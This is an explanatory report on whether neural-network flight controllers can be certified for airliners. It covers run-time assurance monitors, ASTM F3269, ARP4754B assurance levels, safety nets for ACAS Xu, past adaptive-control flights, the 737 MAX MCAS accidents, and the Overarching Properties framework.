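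The Overarching Properties, a framework developed by a working group with NASA and the FAA, require the applicant to argue that the defined behaviour is what people want from the system, that the implementation is correct, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The framework does not prescribe either kind of evidence. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied this framework and EASA's process to a learned system that identifies the devices connected to an aircraft computer. Many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they concern human users. The Overarching Properties helped the team find several "defeaters", reasons why the safety argument might fail. The argument about extras is hard to make for any large network, because its developers cannot separate the weights that serve the intended behaviour from those that don't.

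### What a level A controller would need

Some of the steps would be easier for a level A function such as the inner pitch loop than for a camera-based system. The controller has only a few numerical inputs, so developers can divide its operational design domain (ODD) into boxes and check that each contains data. Solvers can also prove properties over large ranges of those inputs.

Other steps would have to become much stronger. Training data are a particular problem because a controller's commands affect its later inputs. If developers train a network on recordings of a good conventional autopilot, the data will contain few examples of an aircraft with its nose far too high, because the autopilot rarely lets that happen. A slightly worse network might get into that position, for which it has had little training. The developers would need data from the situations their own network creates,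 and those change each time they retrain it.

An applicant would have to verify whole flights as well as single commands, and show stability throughout the operational design domain (ODD) instead of near selected points. The applicant would probably also have to prove that the trained and installed models stay close for every input, instead of comparing them on sample inputs. Another requirement would be a substitute for the tracing and structural coverage that DO-178C requires at level A. The sign study used a second network as a substitute, but its architecture was designed for level C, and the study did not show how often both networks fail together.

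The hardest requirement to meet would be the limit on errors with new data. EASA already lacks a practical theoretical method for bounding these errors in large networks at level C. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate near one in a billion, so the measurements the FAA prefers could not show that a network meets the limit at level A. Process evidence could not show this either, because there is no long service record of well-run training producing networks with very few dangerous errors. Conventional software development has decades of such experience to support it.

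Most published work is also limited to the lower levels. *DEM* (2024), which proposes a method for certifying the outputs of image classifiers in aerospace, notes that earlier studies had discussed levels D and C but that no network had reached level A. A NASA report identifies the evidence needed to assure learned components, mainly static networks trained offline on labelled examples, but calls its suggestions for a certification process preliminary. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drafting ARP6983/ED-324 has not yet agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

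## Can a conventional monitor make a learned controller acceptable?

Nobody can yet show that a neural network by itself is reliable enough to control an airliner at level A. Designers who use run-time assurance instead accept that the network will sometimes issue an unsafe command, and add a conventional program, the monitor, to catch it and hand control to a backup. The applicant then needs the most rigorous evidence only for the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, which can all be ordinary software.

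### How the takeover works

Suppose a network guides an aeroplane through mountains by proposing a flight-path command several times a second. The monitor takes the aeroplane's position, speed and angle of descent, looks up the terrain ahead, and calculates whether the backup could still avoid the ground if it took over after this command. If so, the switch passes the command to the conventional inner loop. If not, the switch connects the backup, which levels the wings and pulls up. The monitor may return control to the network once the aeroplane is clear of the terrain.

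The takeover has to come while there is still room to recover. Over flat ground, the height needed is roughly

h = V t sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where V is the speed, γ the angle of descent, t the delay before the pull-up starts, g the acceleration due to gravity, and n the lift during the pull-up as a multiple of the aeroplane's weight. The first term is the height lost during the delay and the second is the height lost during the pull-up.

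An aeroplane descending at 10 degrees and 100 metres per second needs about 33 metres of height to level off, assuming a one-second delay before it pulls up with lift equal to twice its weight. At 30 degrees it needs 187 metres, or 287 metres if the delay is two seconds longer. Designers would add a margin for errors in the measurements and the terrain map.

The formula does not depend on how the network works. The monitor has a few numerical inputs and a requirement that engineers can write down, so they can trace and test it under DO-178C in the usual way.

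Computer scientists call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers and update software on running systems. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

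A weak backup restricts the network. If the backup in the example could produce lift of only 1.3 times the weight, the 30-degree descent would need 505 metres instead of 187, and the monitor would have to intervene much earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in terms of the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the vehicle back to safe operation. The researchers gave a mobile robot several backups to switch between, which enlarged the region in which the learned controller could act. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

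### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM sets out the aviation version in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the untrusted part the complex function, which can be a neural network, a commercial product with no aviation paperwork, or a person. Four trusted components surround it. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects one source of commands, and one or more recovery functions act as backups.

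The standard uses two boundaries. The backup takes over when the aircraft crosses the inner one, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The gap between them gives the backup room to recover. In the mountain example, the outer boundary might be 50 metres above the ground, and the inner one would be higher by however much height the aircraft needs to pull up. After taking over, the backup may bring the aircraft back inside the inner boundary, keep it safely between the two, or fail to stop it from crossing the outer one.

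Designers also have to work out where the protection exists:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one backup can recover the aircraft, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. Coverage is the set of conditions in at least one R and at least one M. For example, if the backup works only above 120 knots and the terrain map covers only the Alps, the system protects the aircraft only above 120 knots in the Alps. F3269 forbids designers from using the system outside its coverage.

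ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to prevent harmful jolts when the switch changes over. It also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. Run-time assurance is partly intended to let developers improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

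ASTM first approved F3269 in 2017, with a title that mentioned only unmanned aircraft. The title of the 2021 revision refers to aircraft systems in general, although according to its text, the committee wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and it may apply to some aspects of crewed ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, describe the thinking behind the revision. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but applicants still need the regulator's agreement to use it.

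### What a monitor does to the numbers

Suppose the network issues a command that would destroy the aeroplane once in 1,000 flight hours, and an independent monitor misses one such command in 10,000. The rate of catastrophe is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This rate meets the limit for a hazardous condition but is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. To meet the catastrophic limit, the monitor could miss no more than one unsafe command in a million.

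Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. For example, ice may block an airspeed probe that both programs use. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

Improving the monitor hardly helps, because it cannot catch this 1% of commands however well its logic works.

| Unsafe commands whose cause also blinds the monitor | Catastrophes per hour if it misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest | Catastrophes per hour if it misses 1 in a million of the rest |
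|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor therefore needs its own sensors, or at least a way to detect faults in the shared ones. But a monitor is less likely than a second neural network to make the same mistake as the controller, because it solves a different and simpler problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

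An applicant would find it hard to prove the monitor's miss rate by waiting for the network to issue unsafe commands. Showing a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million unsafe commands without a miss. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, that is three billion flight hours, the same as testing the whole system without counting the monitor separately. But engineers can generate unsafe commands deliberately, and a simulator that tried ten a second would get through three million in three and a half days. Engineers can also formally verify a monitor with few inputs.

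The FAA's approach assigns no failure rate to software, including the monitor's logic, so the probabilities would describe only the monitor's hardware and sensors. If the hardware fails once in a million hours and a self-test checks it before every two-hour flight, the average chance that it has already failed is one in a million. If maintenance staff test it only every 1,000 hours, that chance rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the rate of catastrophe to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the FAA counted the network's unsafe commands as active failures, their rate would also be 100 times the agency's 2024 limit for situations where the monitor has already failed.

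The backup adds its own risk, because it may be unavailable or unable to recover the aircraft. The network's quality still matters too. If retraining made unsafe commands ten times as common, the rate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, even with the same monitor. The applicant would need to limit that rate before relying on F3269 for easy updates.

### Can the network have a lower assurance level?

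ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets designers divide a critical function between independent parts. The rule, which it takes over from the previous edition, offers two options when more than one part must go wrong to cause the failure:

| Failure condition | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One part at level A, the others at C or higher | Two parts at level B, the others at C or higher |
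| Hazardous | One part at level B, the others at D or higher | Two parts at level C, the others at D or higher |

A part needs a higher level than the table gives if its errors alone could cause something worse. The parts must also be independent in function and development, so that one mistaken requirement or shared piece of code cannot make them all fail. For the mountain flight, a level A monitor and backup could in principle protect against a level C network. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that aviation literature gives designers relatively little guidance on how architecture affects the safety requirements for each part.

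Level C is also the highest level EASA allows for learned components, but its ban on reducing levels within an AI/ML constituent can be read in two ways. On the first reading, designers can assign level C to the whole constituent because an independent monitor is outside it, as long as nothing inside the constituent goes below C. On the second, the network serves a level A function, so assigning it level C is itself a forbidden reduction.

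The word "within" in EASA's text slightly favours the first reading, but the second fits the agency's reason for the limit, which is a lack of experience. An applicant would have to settle the question with EASA before building an aircraft that depends on the answer.

EASA's objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07 ask for systems that can monitor whether the inputs lie within the expected range and distribution, whether the outputs stay within performance limits, and whether the component's confidence is high enough. EASA lists these checks alongside its other objectives for learned components and does not offer them as a way to avoid the ban on levels A and B.

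ASTM F3269 is more permissive. It bases the assurance level of the parts around the complex function on the harm that function could cause, but the function itself may have no recognised assurance. An applicant who combined F3269 with ARP4754B would still have to develop the network to level C if that harm could be catastrophic.

The FAA-funded report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses run-time assurance together with contingency management, which means planning what the aircraft will do when something goes wrong. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that safe use in critical systems still needs significant advances in both assurance and certification, so it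 offers little support for treating a monitor as a ready solution.

### Limits that a monitor can check

Run-time assurance works best when the danger can be expressed as limits on quantities that the aircraft measures reliably, such as a minimum speed, a maximum bank angle, a minimum height above terrain, or the edge of a permitted area.

The US Air Force already uses such a system on its F-16s to avoid collisions with the ground, and ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as its main worked example. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. It would work the same way if a network replaced the pilot, because it monitors the aircraft's path.

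Landing is harder to monitor, because an aeroplane has to approach the ground and touch it. A monitor that measures only height cannot distinguish a landing on the runway from one beside it. It also needs the runway's position, which the camera network is supposed to estimate.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, examines a hypothetical design of this kind. After touchdown, three cameras send images to three neural networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft. Paul and colleagues class a misleading combined estimate as catastrophic because the system would then steer the wrong way.

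Each network has a filter that rejects unusual images, but a network can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary. In the study, a quarter of the model's 179,327 training images were taken at night, so a filter based on the training data should not treat night images as unusual. Yet the model's squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. If all three networks used this model, they would all become less accurate at nightfall, and comparing them might not reveal it. The model is small and used only simulated images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real product.

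A conventional monitor could check part of the answer by comparing the angle of the nose with the difference between the measured heading and the runway's known direction. It could also compare the camera's estimate of sideways distance with a satellite position. If the satellite position is reliable enough for the monitor to reject errors above 10 metres, the check is useful on a 45-metre runway, where an aeroplane whose wheels are 10 metres apart can be up to 17.5 metres off the centreline before a wheel leaves the pavement. On a 23-metre taxiway, the wheels reach the edge after 6.5 metres, so the monitor would accept some errors large enough to take a wheel off the pavement.

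Better satellite positioning would help, but a monitor accurate enough to catch every dangerous error could do most of the network's job itself. The camera is also most useful when the satellite signal fails, which is when a monitor that relies on that signal can't check the network. Designers therefore look for several partial checks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a camera-guided taxiing system with separate monitors based on inertial sensors, satellite positions and conventional computer vision. A selector continuously chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. He and Schumann combine a run-time monitor with statistical analysis for a similar system that follows the runway centreline.

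### The cost of taking over unnecessarily

A monitor can reduce its misses by taking over earlier, but it will then intervene more often when the network is right. Suppose it takes over wrongly once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would have 3,000 unnecessary takeovers a year. If one in a million of these led to a catastrophe, the rate would be

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

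The false alarms alone would then reach the limit for a catastrophic condition. A monitor that checks ten commands a second checks 36 million in 1,000 hours, so it must judge nearly all of them correctly to intervene wrongly only once in that time.

The harm depends on the backup's manoeuvre. A sudden pull-up can injure passengers not wearing seat belts, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the way of the next one to land. The goals of the Collins Aerospace design therefore include avoiding unnecessary stops as well as staying on the pavement, and its monitor can order the aircraft to slow down instead of stopping.

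Another problem is chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth near the boundary. Designers can prevent it by using different limits for taking over and giving control back. In the mountain example, the backup might take over at 187 metres and keep control until the aeroplane has climbed to 250 metres. *Synergistic Simplex* describes designs that reduce false takeovers by letting the safe and learned parts share information. This sharing could weaken their independence, so an applicant would have to show that a fault cannot spread across the link.

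ASTM wants the designer to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. The network affects this rate too. If a network often flies close to the limits, the backup may fly the aircraft much of the time.

### Safety nets that store the network's mistakes

Monitors check commands in flight, but for some networks developers can find the mistakes before the aircraft flies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, one that gives turning advice and one that tells the pilot to climb or descend.

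As in the ACAS Xu prototype, small networks replace a table of advice. The table here gives advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters. The team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the trained networks on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction for that point if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

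| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

One MiB is slightly more than a million bytes. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4,096 MiB for a version of ACAS X that uses only tables, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

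The combined program gives the same advice as the table at every grid point. Its generalisation gap there is zero, so the applicant does not need the statistical bounds that EASA finds hard to obtain for large networks. Even a poor network would be acceptable on this argument, because the stored corrections would fix its errors, though they would take up more memory.

The guarantee holds only if the network on the aircraft produces the same outputs as the one the developers checked. A rounding difference could change the advice at a point with no stored correction. Developers could rule this out by repeating the full check on the avionics computer. Checking all 36.5 million points would take about 28 minutes on the team's workstation processor, so a computer 100 times slower would finish in about two days.

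The guarantee does not cover states between grid points. If the 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's assumed position sideways by about 4,400 feet. The original tables interpolate between points in such cases. An earlier safety-net study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one time to closest approach.

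The full systems are also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu at a similar grid spacing, more than 20,000 times as many as in each part of their turning system. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers before training starts, so it can compress an existing conventional system but can't be used for a runway camera, which has no such table.

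### What happened when adaptive controllers flew

For decades, experimental and military aircraft have flown with controllers that learn or adapt. An early example was the MH-96, the adaptive control system on the third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. The MH-96 adjusted its gains, the equivalents of K₁ in the pitch formula, during flight. It raised a gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point. This was useful because the aircraft flew from dense air into almost none. The MH-96 followed a simple written rule and had no neural network.

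On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an experiment degraded the control system and increased the workload of the pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft drifted off its heading near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet and then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was then in a steep inverted dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented it from reducing its pitch gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the loads exceeded 15 times the force of gravity, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

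The investigators attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, so the adaptive system did not start the accident, but it made recovery impossible. An independent monitor that reduced the gain according to speed and air density might have stopped the oscillation, but it would have had to work in a dive that nobody had planned for.

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested in-service learning on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. A neural network added corrections to a conventional controller's commands and kept adjusting its weights in flight. To imitate damage, the researchers locked one of the two movable tail surfaces and had pilots fly in formation with another aircraft. With the network on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards a rolling oscillation that the pilot's corrections made worse. A limiter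 on the network's commands and the pilot's ability to return to the standard control system kept this from causing an accident.

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents for DARPA, the US defence research agency, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control at any time, though the programme reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft's simulation system also automatically disconnects an experimental controller that exceeds set limits. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, far faster than civil certification would allow.

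In May and June 2025, a Saab Gripen E fighter flew three times under the control of Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur chose manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, and on the last flight it faced a real Gripen D. The pilot stayed on board and could take over. Two American prototypes for uncrewed combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October that year, but flying without a pilot is not evidence that a learned component controlled them.

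These flights show that learned controllers can perform demanding manoeuvres under supervision, but there were too few flights to establish how rare failures are. Even if none of the X-62A's 21 flights had a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight. The same calculation for the three Gripen flights gives 63%.

Clearance for such flights is also much narrower than civil certification. A test organisation approves a few flights by one aircraft, within agreed limits. It can keep the aircraft high above the ground and away from other traffic, and monitor the flight from a control room. The test pilot knows the risks and usually has an ejection seat. A civil type certificate allows many airlines to fly paying passengers in the approved design for decades, in all the conditions the certificate covers.

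Military authorities may also accept a risk because a mission requires it. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military aviation lagged behind civil aviation in work on certifying learned systems, which in military use may have to cope with air combat and hostile threats. To use the X-62A's record in an application to certify an airliner, a manufacturer would first have to explain what replaces the safety pilot, who was both an independent monitor and a backup on every flight.

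## Does conventional flight software meet the standard asked of learned software?

A level A flight-control program has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and no manufacturer runs one before certification for the three billion hours needed to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Much of the case against learned components rests on the same two limits, since nobody can test a network that processes runway images on every possible image or for long enough to show that it meets that failure rate. Anyone who rejects a network for either reason should, to be consistent, also reject the conventional software in existing airliners.

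The premises of this double-standard objection appear in Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), which describes a puzzle in DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. Regulators set a tolerable rate for each class of failure, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels only add more of them. Rushby finds that few people have tried to explain why more evidence of correctness should lead to fewer failures, and he concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the approach works, or why. He was writing about conventional software and does not use the puzzle to argue for neural networks. Kyle Ford's principle of judging a feature by its behaviour comes closer to that argument.

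### What conventional developers offer instead

The usual reply is that regulators never relied on exhaustive testing or measured failure rates for complex software. They rely instead on people being able to read the code, trace a fault to a requirement and correct both, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights.

Rushby offers a way to make this reply more precise, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. He calls a program perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it flew. In simplified form,

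P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that a protection program is imperfect and typically require enough random testing to show that its probability of failure is below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that any imperfect program will fail, so they rely on careful development to make imperfection very unlikely.

For a runway camera, the first factor is close to 1, because its developers have already seen it make mistakes. The second factor alone would then have to be brought down to 10⁻⁹, which testing cannot do. There is therefore a reason to treat the camera differently from conventional code. This argument is weaker for a small pitch controller with three inputs, because a solver might prove its important properties over the whole input range, which would give engineers some reason to think it perfect.

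The reply also assumes that conventional development makes the first factor tiny, which Rushby doubts. Judging from known incidents, he thinks recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If system testing has limited the second factor to 10⁻³, level A development may reduce the first factor, the probability of imperfection, only to about 10⁻⁴. These are rough guesses, and most software failures are not catastrophic, but the estimated failure rate is far higher than one in a billion per hour.

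### The service record

On 26 October 2018, the software safety consultant Dewi Daniels wrote to a mailing list that more than 25,000 certified jet airliners were in service and that no one had ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to a software fault. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed three days later. In a follow-up message, *A small taste of what we're up against* (Daniels, 2018), he mentioned 15 incidents involving software that he had listed in 2011 and described three cases.

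| Case | What the software did | What its designers had not allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, Warsaw, 1993 | Delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust for nine seconds after touchdown | A landing in a strong crosswind |
| Boeing 777, near Perth, 2005 | Used an accelerometer that had failed in 2001, and the aircraft pitched up | A second accelerometer failure after the unit had lost its record of the first |
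| Airbus A330, near Learmonth, 2008 | Commanded the nose down | Several brief spikes in the angle-of-attack data |

The last two cases involved software built to DO-178A, an even older edition. Daniels and Rushby both attribute most such incidents to faulty requirements, and Rushby attributes essentially none to programming errors. This suggests that DO-178 is good at making code match its requirements, which is its purpose.

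It also makes accidents caused by software hard to count. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, who replied to Daniels on the list, pointed out that when a program does what its specification says and an accident results, some people call that a software fault and others do not. He thought software had arguably played a part in other fatal accidents.

Even on the favourable count, a good average record is weak evidence of how safe the next program will be. If 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, ten years without a crash caused by software would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of such crashes at about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software aboard. That would be an excellent result, but it pools thousands of different programs. Two crashes in those ten years would give an average of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still below that limit, even if both came from one new program that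 had flown only a tiny part of the hours.

Investigators found that the spikes behind the A330 upset had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, so testing would probably not have revealed them. Yet if each occurrence had destroyed an aircraft, the rate would have been more than 20 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

Rushby suspected that flight software's safety record was partly due to factors outside the standard, such as experienced companies, slow changes in aircraft design and thorough accident investigation. He worried that outsourcing was weakening some of these while the amount of flight software doubled every two years. A company new to aviation could satisfy DO-178C without having any of this experience. The record is still better evidence than learned components have, since Luettig and colleagues found in 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no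 AI components.

### MCAS, a conventional program that did what it was designed to do

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional, deterministic software. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that carries the elevator.

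MCAS took its reading from a single sensor, which on Lion Air Flight 610 was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. According to the FAA (2020), whenever a false high reading persisted and the pilot released the electric trim switch, MCAS reset itself and moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If a pilot undid only 1 degree of a 2.5-degree command each time, three commands would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees further nose-down. The crews of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, could not counter the accumulated movement with the elevator alone. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

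The official reviews attribute the danger to the design of MCAS and the assumptions behind it, not to a coding error. According to a passage AirInsight quotes from Indonesia's final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as a major failure condition, which did not require more rigorous analysis. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings reports that the investigators concluded these expectations were wrong and inconsistent with the major classification.

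That classification greatly affected how reliable the design had to be. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. That rate is just acceptable for a major condition but 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

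The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had stopped updating its safety assessment too early. The assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, in which MCAS acted only at high speed. After flight tests, Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case. It also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it assumed that the crew would retrim the aircraft after each one.

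This history weakens the claim that human review makes conventional software trustworthy, since readable requirements help only if the right people read them. Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several documents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists could not have learned its inputs and limits from the documents they received. The FAA had also delegated approval of key safety documents to Boeing's own certification staff. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these staff. The review panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

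The table considers which of the demands in this debate would have exposed the fault.

| Demand | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|
| Tracing code to requirements | Probably not, because the dangerous behaviour was in the requirements |
| Structural coverage | No, for the same reason |
| Testing every input against the requirements | No, because a program can pass every such test and still be dangerous |
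| Formal verification | Only if someone had written the right property, such as "the elevator can always overcome the stabiliser" |
| The ban on single failures | Yes, if Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic |
| Tests with crews who react late or not at all | Probably |
| An independent monitor | Probably, if it had compared both sensors |

The requirements that are hardest for neural networks to meet would have done little to prevent these accidents. The requirements that would have helped apply to the whole system, whether or not it includes a neural network. If Boeing had trained a network to imitate MCAS and given it the same single sensor, the same accidents could have happened.

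MCAS also supports the reply to the objection in one respect, because engineers could state exactly what was wrong with the design once investigators understood it. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and to stop while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the pitch. Reviewers can check each of these rules, whereas a network has no such rules to check or edit. Still, being able to explain the fault did not guarantee a quick repair. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that relied on a revised crew procedure instead of a software fix, and the second crash followed four months later.

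### Should a learned component only have to beat the pilot?

One alternative to the present standard is to compare a learned function with whatever it replaces. Jon Hanlon of Zipline defended learned software by comparing it with a human pilot. The car industry already tends toward this approach. According to Luettig and colleagues, the industry uses millions of driving hours as evidence of safety and expects human drivers to intervene when something goes wrong.

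The comparison is easiest when no pilot is able to fly the aircraft. Paul and colleagues suggest that an AI-based landing system could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Like the emergency landing system that might qualify for EASA's net safety benefit, this backup would have to prevent more accidents than it causes by taking over mistakenly.

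Software that replaces a healthy crew has to be judged against the safety record of crewed airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a pilotless airliner does no worse would take about 7.5 to 9 million flights without a fatal crash. That is hundreds of times less testing than three billion hours, but still far beyond any test programme. The crash rate also includes every cause, from weather to engine failure, so a learned function would have to cause fatal crashes less often than that for the whole aircraft to match it.

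The main objection is that accident statistics record pilots' failures much better than their successes. Suppose that in five million flights, pilots cause one accident and prevent ten others by dealing with faults or bad weather. A machine that made none of their mistakes but handled only eight of those ten emergencies would have two accidents where the pilots had one. An applicant who looked only at accidents caused by pilots would conclude that the machine was safer. A fair comparison would have to include the emergencies that ended well, including those a pilot resolved so easily that nobody reported them.

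The comparison is easier when a network replaces a conventional program, because engineers can run both on the same inputs. It may still be misleading if the test cases omit the situations in which the network performs worse.

### Judging the product by argument

The other alternative, the Overarching Properties, would replace a fixed list of activities with three claims that the applicant must argue for. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, call them Intent (the written description correctly and completely captures what people need), Correctness (the product does what the description says under foreseeable conditions) and Innocuity (anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm).

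The idea came out of FAA-sponsored workshops, and the group presented it publicly in September 2016. Its members then tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the three properties, but gave up after case studies in 2018 exposed problems. NASA published the defining document in 2019, though Holloway says in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that it is not official guidance. Supporters in industry include Kimberly Wasson of the air taxi company Joby Aviation, who wrote a guide to constructing the arguments with Holloway, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (2022).

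For a runway camera, Intent would cover the required accuracy on new images, Correctness would cover the tests that measure this accuracy, and Innocuity would cover the argument that the aircraft stays safe when the camera captures something unfamiliar. Applicants would no longer have to present structural coverage of a network as if it were meaningful evidence, but they would have to state what they offer in its place and why it is enough.

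This can expose gaps. Researchers studying a network that monitors aircraft battery health could support the claim of Innocuity but not fully support Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. In the runway alignment study by Paul and colleagues, a model trained only on afternoon images had a squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 69 at night. If night landings are foreseeable, an argument for the model's Correctness fails, however carefully the developers followed their procedure.

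Critics complain that the properties are too abstract to be practical. Daw and Holloway answer with a list of projects that includes an autopilot, code generators and several learned systems. Most are research case studies, and Daw and Holloway do not report that any led to a certified product. The list shows that engineers can write arguments based on the properties, but not that a regulator would accept them for a critical function.

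A more serious objection is that a persuasive argument can be wrong. Rushby recalls that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case, a similar document, worthless. He notes that a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry, while a safety case depends on the few people who write and review it. Daw and Holloway accept that assessors would have to judge reasoning instead of working through a checklist, and that this would require new regulatory processes. The FAA office that struggled to follow MCAS through Boeing's documents might find it difficult to judge such arguments.

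An honest argument for Intent should have revealed that the requirements for MCAS lacked a safe limit on repeated commands. But the properties take the safety assessment as an input and do not cover how engineers carry it out, so the mistaken "major" classification could have passed into the argument. The framework's condition that the assessment address the whole product might have helped more, because Boeing's assessment stopped two revisions before the software that the FAA certified.

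Neither the comparison with pilots nor the Overarching Properties removes the shortage of evidence about rare failures.

### What does exclusion cost?

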